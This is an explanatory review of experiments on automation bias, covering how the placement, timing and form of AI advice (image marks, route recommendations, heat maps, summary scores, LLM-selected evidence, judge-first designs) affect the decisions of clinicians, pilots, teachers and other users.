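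The 2013 scores come from old software, and automatic marks might work better with a modern AI that draws fewer wrong ones. But many radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted an overlay they could switch on and off. Such a switch shows every mark at once, so it lacks the feature that Hupse and colleagues tested.

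### What readers do when current AI is wrong

The newest reader studies compare marks with no AI, not with another layout, but some record where people look. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). With the AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and fixated on less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Looking at less of the image therefore didn't reduce their accuracy on average, though it would be a disadvantage whenever the AI missed a cancer in the part they skipped.

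Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite with chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 films with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lump, they looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film and looked at more of the lungs. They always read the films with boxes first, so they may have been more thorough because the task was new.

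Only one of the three radiologists was badly misled by the AI's display. On 12 films with an unmarked lump and no other box, this radiologist was right about two with the display and eight without it. On 12 normal films with a wrong box, the radiologist was right about two with the display and seven without it. The other two did slightly better on the unmarked lumps with the display than without it, and got one and two fewer normal films right when shown the wrong boxes. The misled radiologist was also by far the fastest, typically spending about five seconds on a correctly marked film, while the others spent 13 to 15. The boxes didn't cause this speed, since the radiologist was just as quick without them, but people who read quickly may depend on the boxes more.

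*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on how readers perform when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixated slightly less often on these images.

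Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, compared with 21% without the AI. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score and displayed any area scoring at least 10 out of 100. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a harmless area when working alone, but only two did with the AI, which gave its marks scores of 10 and 35. A low score may have reassured them, in which case the supposedly wrong mark was closer to correct advice.

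In other tasks, wrong marks can still mislead experts, and especially beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless variation, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clearly normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

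An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead readers with or without an overlay. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study missed many more cancers after seeing only the word "Normal" in the corner. Readers get much the same message from a film without marks as from a panel that reports no findings. An overlay adds a further risk when a film has both a mark and an unmarked problem, because the mark draws attention away from the problem.

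### When the gain should outweigh the harm

A mark should help most when the target is hard to find but easy to recognise, and when the evidence that would show the mark is wrong lies inside it, as with a knife in a crowded bag. In the case of the man with the old scar, the patch is easy to find and the evidence against the label lies outside the outline. For such cases, an adjacent display with the relevant line of the patient's history is a better choice.

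The harm from wrong and missing marks also depends on how common the disease is. If six in 1,000 women have breast cancer, an AI that marks 80% of cancers and wrongly marks 20% of healthy women will correctly mark about five women and wrongly mark about 199. Of the 796 or so without a mark, only about one has cancer. A reader soon learns to doubt the marks, but has little experience that would teach them to doubt an unmarked film. In routine screening, missing marks should therefore be the greater danger for experienced readers. At least half the images in the three eye-tracking studies showed disease, so those readers had more reason to keep searching than they would have at work.

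Automatic marks suit problems that readers tend to overlook, such as specks of calcium. If readers see a problem but misjudge it, as they may with a mass, marks on request are more suitable. One program could use both, marking calcium automatically and showing its assessment of a mass only when the reader selects it.

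## Recommending an answer or presenting evidence

In most of the experiments so far, an aid gave an answer and the researchers varied where or how it appeared. An automated system can also help without giving an answer, by showing the available options, collecting findings from several places, or setting out the arguments for and against a diagnosis. The person then makes the decision without a recommendation to follow, though wrong or incomplete findings can still mislead them.

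For the man with the old scar, the program would show evidence instead of the label "pneumonia". It might list the pale patch, the normal blood test, the absence of fever and the X-ray from four years ago. A designer could also show both the list and the label. Experiments have compared these options in a few tasks, with mixed results.

### Showing the limits instead of a route

The line across the bars in the experiment by Kneeland and colleagues was a small example of ecological interface design. Such a display shows limits that may be physical, such as terrain or bad weather, or procedural, such as a minimum safe altitude. In a fuller version, the computer works out all the possible options and the person chooses among them.

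Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared this approach with a plain recommendation. Eight helicopter pilots flew to a series of three targets in a simulator. They had to avoid areas of bad weather, take the shortest safe route, and watch a small fuel reserve, which the researchers measured in kilometres of flight. Each pilot used three displays:

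- **Baseline:** a map with the helicopter, the targets and the bad weather, drawn as red circles.
- **Advisory:** the same map with a recommended route drawn on it. The computer considered only routes with a single turn and chose the shortest safe one.
- **Constraint-based:** the same map with a highlighted area containing every turning point that would avoid the weather, and ellipses showing how much distance each would add.

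The distances from any point on an ellipse to two fixed points inside it add up to the same total. In these ellipses, the fixed points are the helicopter and the next target, so a turn anywhere on the first ellipse adds exactly 1 km to the trip, and a turn on the second adds 2 km. If the target is 10 km away, the first ellipse reaches √(5.5² − 5²), or about 2.3 km, to either side at the halfway point. A pilot can see from this that passing a storm there by flying 2 km to either side of the direct line adds less than a kilometre.

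The researchers then created two situations that the computer could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns, so the computer recommended a longer route around both areas. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map but was missing from the computer's calculations. As a result, the recommended route ran through a red circle, and the highlighted "safe" area was also wrong. Each pilot met each situation once with each display.

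| Display | Flew through the gap | Took the shorter way round the new weather | Best decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Advisory | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Constraint-based | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

The difference in the first situation was statistically significant, but the difference in the second, taken alone, did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they were running several tests.

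The advisory display drew its recommendation on top of the map that pilots needed in order to check it. All eight pilots found the gap on the plain map, but when a line on the same map led elsewhere, six missed the gap or passed it up even though the evidence was still in view.

The case with new weather is more informative because the advice was visibly wrong. Pilots did not follow the line through the storm, but half of them still went round on the side it suggested, which was the longer way. Friesen and colleagues think these pilots may have settled for the first workable route, and that seeing the line on the screen had already led them to think of one. A recommendation can therefore influence a decision even after the person has rejected it.

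The longer detours led some pilots to wrongly expect that they had enough fuel to reach the next target after the new weather appeared. Of the seven pilots whose fuel predictions the researchers could use, three made this mistake with the advisory display, one with the constraint-based display, and none with the baseline.

The advice was useful within its limits. On the course with the gap, pilots using it never overestimated their chances of completing the whole course, compared with four overestimates with the baseline and five with the constraint-based display. The researchers deliberately sent every pilot into situations the computer could not handle, so the six good decisions out of 16 can't be used to estimate how often such advice would mislead pilots in normal operations.

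The constraint-based display also contained errors, and pilots coped with them, but they did no better with it than with the plain map. Friesen and colleagues had expected it to help most when new weather appeared, but seven good decisions against six is no evidence of that. Pilots said it was hard to learn and demanded a lot of work, and some ignored parts of it. They preferred the advisory display, even for flights on which its route ran through a storm.

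### Findings with and without a recommendation

A recommendation did better in emergency medicine. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 doctors and other trained providers who treat severe injuries. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. A recording described each case for about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide which treatments the child needed. The researchers chose cases in which at least one of two decisions, whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to perform brain surgery, was a close call, and they analysed those two decisions.

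In three cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same screen also showed a recommendation and an estimated risk for each of the two treatments after the description ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made nine of each participant's 12 recommendations right and three wrong.

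With findings and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times the odds without AI. With findings alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the true effect could be anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. The two AI screens did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that findings and recommendations together improved decisions compared with no AI, but it does not show that the recommendations caused the improvement.

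The timing of the answers casts more doubt on the recommendation's role. Many participants decided while the voice was still speaking. Of the final answers they gave in that period, 56% were right without AI, 55% with the findings alone, and 64% in the cases that would later bring a recommendation. Until then, the two AI screens offered the same kind of information, so reading a recommendation cannot have produced the gap between 55% and 64%. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted answers, because an early wrong answer that a participant later corrected no longer counts as early. But in the 408 decisions in cases with a recommendation, participants changed only 16 wrong answers to right ones after it appeared.

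Wrong recommendations did little damage. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the participant was still working on the case, and 34 of those decisions ended in a wrong answer. In 26 of the 34, the participant had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. After it appeared, only two participants switched to a wrong answer and six gave a wrong first answer. Advice that arrives after most people have decided has little chance to mislead them, so these figures do not show how the same doctors would have treated a recommendation that was on the screen from the start.

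Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, examined both the number and kind of errors people make. They analysed the answers of 290 people from the UK to word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some included to mislead, and the participant had to decide whether a certain theme was present among them. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group had what Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven support, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation.

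Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups with recommendations were readier to say that a theme was present, however. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory, here in the form

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that people recognised, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent themes that they reported as present. Z converts each share into standard deviations. A value of 0 means no bias towards yes or no, and a higher value means a person needs more evidence before saying yes. In the statistical model, the value without AI was 1.16. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation. With hypothesis-driven support it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. Participants with hypothesis-driven support also took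 the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it is a fault depends on people's initial threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's sensitivity (d') is 1. With a threshold of 1.16, this person recognises 25% of the themes that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are absent. With a threshold of 0.82, the shares are 37% and 9%. If half the puzzles contain the theme, lowering the threshold raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 64%. The best threshold in that case is 0, so the recommendations would have moved overcautious people closer to it.

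The measure also averages over yes and no recommendations. Meyer and Kuchar's theory implies that a person who uses an aid well should need less evidence to answer yes after the aid recommends yes, and more after it recommends no. If the AI recommended yes more often than these cautious participants would have answered yes alone, their average threshold would fall even if they weighed its advice sensibly. The result therefore shows that recommendations changed how people decided, but not whether people neglected the words in front of them.

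The puzzle experiment does point to an effect that the medical study could have missed, because Mastrianni and colleagues counted decisions only as right or wrong. A recommendation might make doctors more willing to order a transfusion, so that they overlook fewer bleeding children but treat more who do not need it. The total number of correct decisions could rise while one kind of error became more common, and a hospital would want to know which kind.

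The medical study weakens the case, based on the puzzles, for leaving recommendations out. Keeping one's own standard of evidence does little good if one's decisions are poor, and the unaided doctors were right only a little more than half the time. Evidence without a recommendation did not reliably raise accuracy in any of the three experiments. The pilots did equally well with the plain map, the doctors' gain was uncertain, and the puzzle solvers did about as well alone. The harm from adding a recommendation varied much more. It was large for pilots in situations the computer could not handle, and hardly visible among doctors who had mostly decided before they saw it.

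### A display that gives the reason for an alert

People also sometimes ignore good advice, which is another reason a recommendation may need evidence beside it. Pilots, for example, do not always obey a warning that another aircraft is too close. Pritchett and Vandor (2001), in *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts*, suggested that the rest of the display may be responsible. In a flight simulator, people had to detect possible collisions while two aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. In some conditions the display made the reason for the automatic alert clear (consonance), and in others it encouraged people to judge the danger on a different basis (dissonance). Both could significantly affect how well people detected collisions and how far they agreed with the alerts.

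Suppose an alert is based on where another aircraft is heading, but the display shows only where it is now. The aircraft is still at a comfortable distance when the alert sounds, so the pilot takes the alert for a false alarm. If the display also showed the predicted path, the pilot would see the reason for the alert and be more likely to obey it.

More agreement is an improvement only if the alert is right. Suppose pilots obey 80% of correct alerts and 40% of false ones, and after a redesign they obey 95% of correct alerts and 70% of false ones. They would avoid more real collisions, but they are no better at telling correct alerts from false ones (d' is about 1.1 in both cases). The new display has made them more compliant without helping them check the alerts. A display that improved checking would increase obedience to correct alerts without increasing obedience to false ones.

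A consonant display can easily fail this test because it shows the basis of the alert. If the system has predicted the other aircraft's path wrongly, the screen shows the same wrong path, which matches the wrong alert. To catch the error, the pilot needs information that did not go into the prediction, such as a view out of the window or a radio call. In the X-ray case, a display that justified "pneumonia" by pointing to the pale patch would be consonant, but it would not help the doctor discover the scar.

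### Heat maps, similar cases and arguments on both sides

The same difficulty affects explanations of AI recommendations in medicine. The most common kind is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations. Of these, 37 studied heat maps or related methods that rate how important each part of the input is. Explanations increased trust in about three-quarters of the studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations helped protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

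The table gives some of the review's more informative results. The experiment with 92 radiologists was not one of the 51, because it used hand-designed explanations instead of AI-generated ones.

| What clinicians saw | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with a heat map | 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the verdict, and 88.5% with the verdict and heat map |
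| AI verdict with a heat map, in routine work | 45 emergency doctors | They did not change their diagnoses |
| Heat map, with or without a list of numerical features | 92 radiologists | They relied on wrong suggestions as much as before |
| More and more detail about the tumour's location and the AI's confidence | 28 clinicians | Accuracy fell below the level with the simplest AI display |
| Similar earlier cases | 16 clinicians | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
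| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 clinicians | Accuracy was higher than with a single prediction, and trust better matched the AI's reliability |

Adding the heat map to the AI's verdict improved the neurosurgeons' performance by less than one percentage point, which was not significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the heat map, 31% were changes for the worse. Another study tracked doctors' eyes and found that they spent no more time looking at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A heat map shows a reader where to look, much like the outlines and boxes that radiologists see on films, but it looks the same over an old scar as over pneumonia.

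Earlier cases and opposing arguments give clinicians something to compare with the AI's recommendation. Another patient's film showing a healed scar might make the doctor wonder whether the patch on the current film is also a scar. An argument against pneumonia could include the normal blood test. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work better because clinicians have to weigh alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area.

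The explanation is plausible, but the favourable results come from groups of 16 and 10 clinicians, and a gain of about two percentage points is small. The largest experiment favouring these methods randomly assigned 118 participants to one of three kinds of explanation. The group that saw images altered just enough to change the AI's verdict scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the two groups that saw heat maps. But the participants were not medical experts, and satisfaction with an explanation does not show that someone would notice a wrong verdict. Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of all the studies as at high risk of bias, mostly because few clinicians took part.

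### Summary scores beside the material they summarise

Some systems, such as software that employers use to rate job applicants, reduce a long file to a number and show the number first. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested whether a less condensed rating would make people check more. Their 93 participants, nine out of ten of them full-time students, acted as personnel managers and twice used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants. Half saw one percentage for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality.

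The researchers built three mistakes into each set of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the degree title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

People with the single percentage spent less time on the opening page (106 seconds in the first task, against 181 for people with three ratings), but they did not check the individual pages any less. They also chose about as well, with 4.17 correct applicants out of five in the first task and 4.26 in the second, against 4.28 and 4.43. These results do not support the advice in the paper's abstract that designers should show less condensed data to reduce automation bias.

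The two versions may have been too similar to reveal a difference. Both opening pages showed a few keywords from each CV, but the three ratings were still judgments from the same system. They did not show whether an applicant had the required degree. That evidence was on another page in both versions, so both groups had mostly separate displays. The task was also fairly easy, with averages above four out of five, which left little room for improvement.

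Participants who opened more pages of detailed ratings chose better applicants. A warning that the system could make mistakes led people to open more of these pages in the first task (15 on average, compared with eight without the warning), but they did not choose significantly better applicants. Opening more pages does not prove that people are checking the evidence better, so a test of a display needs to measure their decisions too.

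Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, presented a score and the evidence much closer together. They asked 214 university teachers to grade the same Chinese-language course paper on online education. Before grading, each teacher saw a report from a fictitious AI-text detector that put the paper's "AI content" at either 7% or 87%. Half the teachers in each group then saw four sentences of the paper in red, and the report's wording directed their attention to them. The researchers had written these sentences to be conventional but free of obvious errors.

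| Report | Average grade without red sentences | Average grade with red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 7% AI content | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% AI content | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The higher percentage lowered the paper's grade by about 13 points out of 100 without the red sentences and by about 20 with them. When the percentage was high, adding the red sentences lowered the grade by nine points. They made no reliable difference to the grade when the percentage was low, though teachers rated the language somewhat lower.

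The program's result was overlaid on the text that teachers were judging, with the flagged sentences in red. Teachers could look at those sentences to check the claim, but nothing in a conventional sentence can settle whether a student or a machine wrote it. Teachers who already suspected the paper could read the same sentence as confirmation. Ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.5 out of seven with the mildest report to 2.9 with the harshest, although the argument had not changed.

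Some of this effect may not be automation bias. A teacher who believes that a program wrote the paper has a reason to give fewer marks for originality, and the experiment gave teachers no independent evidence about who wrote it. No group graded the paper without a report, so the 7% report may have raised grades as well as the 87% report lowering them. The red colour always came with different wording, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. All the teachers judged the same paper, and they saw the report before they read the paper. The lower ratings for logic are still hard to defend, since those marks were for the text itself.

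### When the AI also writes the evidence

In the older experiments, the evidence did not depend on the aid. Skitka's gauges, for example, were right whatever the computer recommended. A chatbot built on a large language model often supplies both the answer and the evidence a user would check it against. It chooses the sources that support its answer and describes them in its own words in the same passage, so the answer and the evidence are fully integrated on the screen.

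Suppose a model reads the file of the man with the scar and writes, "The opacity in the right lower lung and the patient's age are consistent with pneumonia." The doctor cannot read the two findings separately from the diagnosis, and the sentence leaves out the scar. If the model missed the old film or gave it too little weight, that mistake produced both a wrong answer and a one-sided account of the evidence that supports it.

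A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this agreement should raise confidence in the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. In the first version, the evidence comes from a source other than the AI, such as a blood test. It supports the AI's answer in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong. In the second version, the AI picks and words the evidence itself, so the evidence supports its answer in 90% of the cases where it is wrong.

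| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is right: independent evidence | Chance that the AI is right: evidence chosen by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the AI | 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.020) = 98% | 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.090) = 90% |
| Evidence contradicts the AI | 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.080) = 36% | 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.010) = 82% |

Supporting evidence that the AI has chosen leaves the person almost exactly where they started, at 90%, though it may feel like a second opinion. More importantly, it exposes only one in ten wrong answers, however close to the AI's answer it is placed, while independent evidence exposes eight in ten.

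Links to outside sources are meant to restore some independence to users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people may rely less on wrong answers if they open the links and check, but may rely more if they take the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. In an earlier study it cites, people rarely clicked the links.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, report some support for both effects. In an experiment they describe, people were more confident in their answers when the model gave sources. Those who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the model, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. In a different study, on fact-checking, people engaged more with sources when the evidence opened within the page, for example from a drop-down button, than when they had to follow a link.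 The effort argument therefore seems to hold for evidence that people would otherwise have to leave the page to read.

Warren and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were right and others wrong. Different groups also saw an indicator of the model's confidence (such as a label or percentage), information about sources, or nothing extra. The indicators had a small effect on how people perceived the chatbot, but it disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

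These results concern impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so they do not show whether any design led people to catch more wrong answers. The researchers' interviews with eight users suggest one way an indicator could backfire. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Another thought a percentage showed how faithfully the answer followed its source.

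The interviewees also saw a design in which clicking a citation opened a panel of excerpts from the web page. An excerpt that the software copies word for word is better evidence than the model's paraphrase, because the model cannot reword it to fit the answer. But the excerpts can still be selected to fit the answer. A panel with three accurate quotations about pneumonia would still leave out the line about the scar, unless something other than the model's answer determined its contents, such as a rule that every previous chest X-ray report must appear.

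## Showing the recommendation at once or after a first judgment

Reading the AI's label first can change how a doctor sees the other evidence, even evidence the AI had no part in choosing. The timing of a recommendation may therefore matter as much as its place on the screen.

The effects of layout and timing are easy to confuse because the two usually change together. An integrated display normally shows the recommendation and the evidence together, while a separate panel often stays closed until the doctor has looked at the film. Suppose a hospital moves the AI's label from a results window, which doctors used to open last, to a place beside the film, and doctors then follow more wrong labels. Because doctors now see the label earlier as well as closer to the film, the hospital can't tell which change caused the increase. A study can separate the two effects only by holding either layout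 or timing constant.

### How a first answer pulls the final one

Anchoring is the tendency of a final judgment to stay close to the first answer a person considers. In the case of the man with the scar, the doctor might see the label "pneumonia" before the film and take it as the working explanation. The doctor then looks for signs of pneumonia and finds a pale patch, which could be many things but now looks like pneumonia. On reaching the normal blood test, the doctor asks whether it rules out pneumonia, instead of what it would suggest by itself. Each finding moves the doctor a little away from the label, but the final judgment stays closer to it than it would if the doctor had seen the same findings without the label.

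A label from a good program is evidence, so a doctor who changes their mind because of it is not necessarily anchoring. But the label should get the same weight whether the doctor reads it first or last, so if the order changes the outcome, the quality of the advice can't explain the difference.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found such an order effect among 278 online shoppers. Participants rated four products from their descriptions, then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in one order or the other. On a five-point scale, the summary moved their attitudes towards its overall assessment by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The ratings had no right answer, so the experiment shows that order affects opinions, but not that it causes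 errors.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the AI's pull on the pathologists' estimates as anchoring too, and also measured it as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who estimates 20% alone, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight in the study by Rosbach and colleagues was 0.51. They did not vary the order, so we can't use this average to distinguish anchoring from sensible use of advice.

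People can also anchor on their own first answer. A doctor who has written "old scar" may defend that diagnosis even when the AI correctly suggests a different one. Asking for a judgment before showing the advice could therefore make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice.

Researchers have mainly compared three sequences:

| Sequence | In the X-ray case |
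|---|---|
| Advice with the evidence | The doctor sees the label and the film at the same time. |
| Advice after a recorded judgment | The doctor enters a diagnosis, then sees the label and can change the diagnosis. |
| Advice only on disagreement | The doctor enters a diagnosis, and the label appears only if it differs. |

### Early experiments with delayed advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited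 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, participants with these three designs chose the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice at once. They followed the AI's mistake in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for immediate advice. But participants without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the three designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%).

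These figures combine all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how much answering first helped. Participants also tended to like and trust an interface less when they did better with it on cases the AI got wrong, so preference is again a poor guide to choosing an interface.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, isolated the effect of timing more cleanly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The screen showed the X-ray on the left and the list of findings beside it, with the AI's confidence next to each finding and a red triangle marking those it classified as present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. For the other eight, the software hid it until they had recorded their diagnoses for that X-ray and clicked a button. Both groups saw the output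 in the same place, next to the findings, so the layout can't explain a difference between them.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% in the other group. The table shows their accuracy on findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, where the correct answer is most certain.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
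| Advice after a recorded diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

The delay seemed to help when the AI was wrong and to hurt when it was right, but these differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% with immediate advice, 90% with delayed advice and 94% for the AI alone.

The red triangles appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above this threshold is another way to examine anchoring. Radiologists with immediate advice reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, an increase of 28 percentage points. In the group with delayed advice, the increase was 15 points (from 25% to 40%). That group made nearly all its diagnoses before seeing any triangles, so much of its increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. If so, the triangles account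 for about 13 of the 28 points.

After recording a first diagnosis, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They called its advice useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists disliked having to stop and reopen work they had just finished. Recording a diagnosis first did not noticeably slow them down, as both groups spent about three minutes on each X-ray on average.

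### Advice only after a contradiction

If the AI gives its advice only when it disagrees with a person's first judgment, people have fewer finished judgments to reconsider. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this sequence in the last of three online experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice, "match" or "mismatch", came from a working face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

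In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs, half with immediate advice and half with advice on request. The second condition resembles the marks on request in mammography. People asked for advice on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two conditions. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with advice on request, partly because they often didn't ask. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but not significantly. They followed advice more often when they had requested it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

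In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, and a similarity score for the faces appeared either automatically or on request. How the score appeared made no overall difference to accuracy. When the score was optional, people requested it for only 13% of the pairs, and they agreed with the AI less often on those pairs. They seem to have asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict.

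The last experiment had 86 participants and 120 pairs. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice and 40 with immediate advice. For the remaining 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then switch. People did better with either kind of advice than without any. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the shares of errors that Kokje and colleagues report.

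| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the faces | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Advice only on disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

The overall difference was not significant, but the differences in the other two columns were. Showing advice only on disagreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, whereas a remedy for automation bias should help when the AI is wrong.

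This follows partly from the rule itself. With only two possible answers, an AI that is wrong can contradict only a person who is right, so its message can only do harm. If the person has made the same mistake, no message appears. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants' first answers were also wrong 26% of the time, and they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one another 12% of the time. With immediate advice, they were wrong on 28% of such pairs, hardly more than the 26% they got wrong unaided. Each person saw only about three such pairs in each condition, so the figures are rough.

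When the AI is right, only people whose first answer was wrong can see its message, so the message can only help. But people still kept 41% of their wrong first answers after seeing the correct advice. They were better at rejecting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice, and kept 84% of the correct first answers that the AI contradicted.

Kokje and colleagues found that people followed correct advice less often when it appeared only after they had given a different answer than when it appeared together with the faces. The difference for wrong advice was not significant. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weaker automation bias, but the two rates cover different cases. Advice shown only on disagreement always contradicts the answer a person has just given, whereas advice shown immediately also covers the easy pairs on which nearly everyone agrees with the AI. Across all pairs,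 final answers matched the AI's more often when advice appeared only on disagreement, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The rule therefore suits an AI that is usually right and makes different mistakes from people. A doctor who mistakes the old scar for pneumonia would get no warning from a program that made the same error.

### Judging before reading generative AI advice

An experiment by Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gives the strongest case for asking people to judge first. Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to three groups and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 descriptions of classroom situations, the students chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched a key that seven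 experts had reviewed.

One group chose a plan and a reason, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation with the case description, answered, reread the case and answered again. A third group had no AI. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan revised them so that each participant with AI received six sound and six misleading ones. In one case, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the tasks. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

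| Final answers that were correct | Misleading advice | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment first | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| Advice first | 37.3% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, students who judged first copied both of its choices 26% of the time, compared with 47% for students who saw it from the start. Those who saw the misleading advice from the start did worse than the group without AI. Those who judged first did not differ reliably from that group, so judging first seems to have removed most of the harm.

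Students who judged first still learned from the AI. They replaced a wrong answer with the correct one in about 20% of the cases with sound advice, and gave up a correct answer in about 10% of the cases with misleading advice.

When the advice was sound, the difference in accuracy was not significant, but Yan points out that the study can't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 percentage points from judging first. The size of the loss matters because half the recommendations in the experiment were misleading, and a useful AI would be wrong much less often. If the loss is one point, as observed, judging first improves average accuracy when the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the loss is 12 points, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time.

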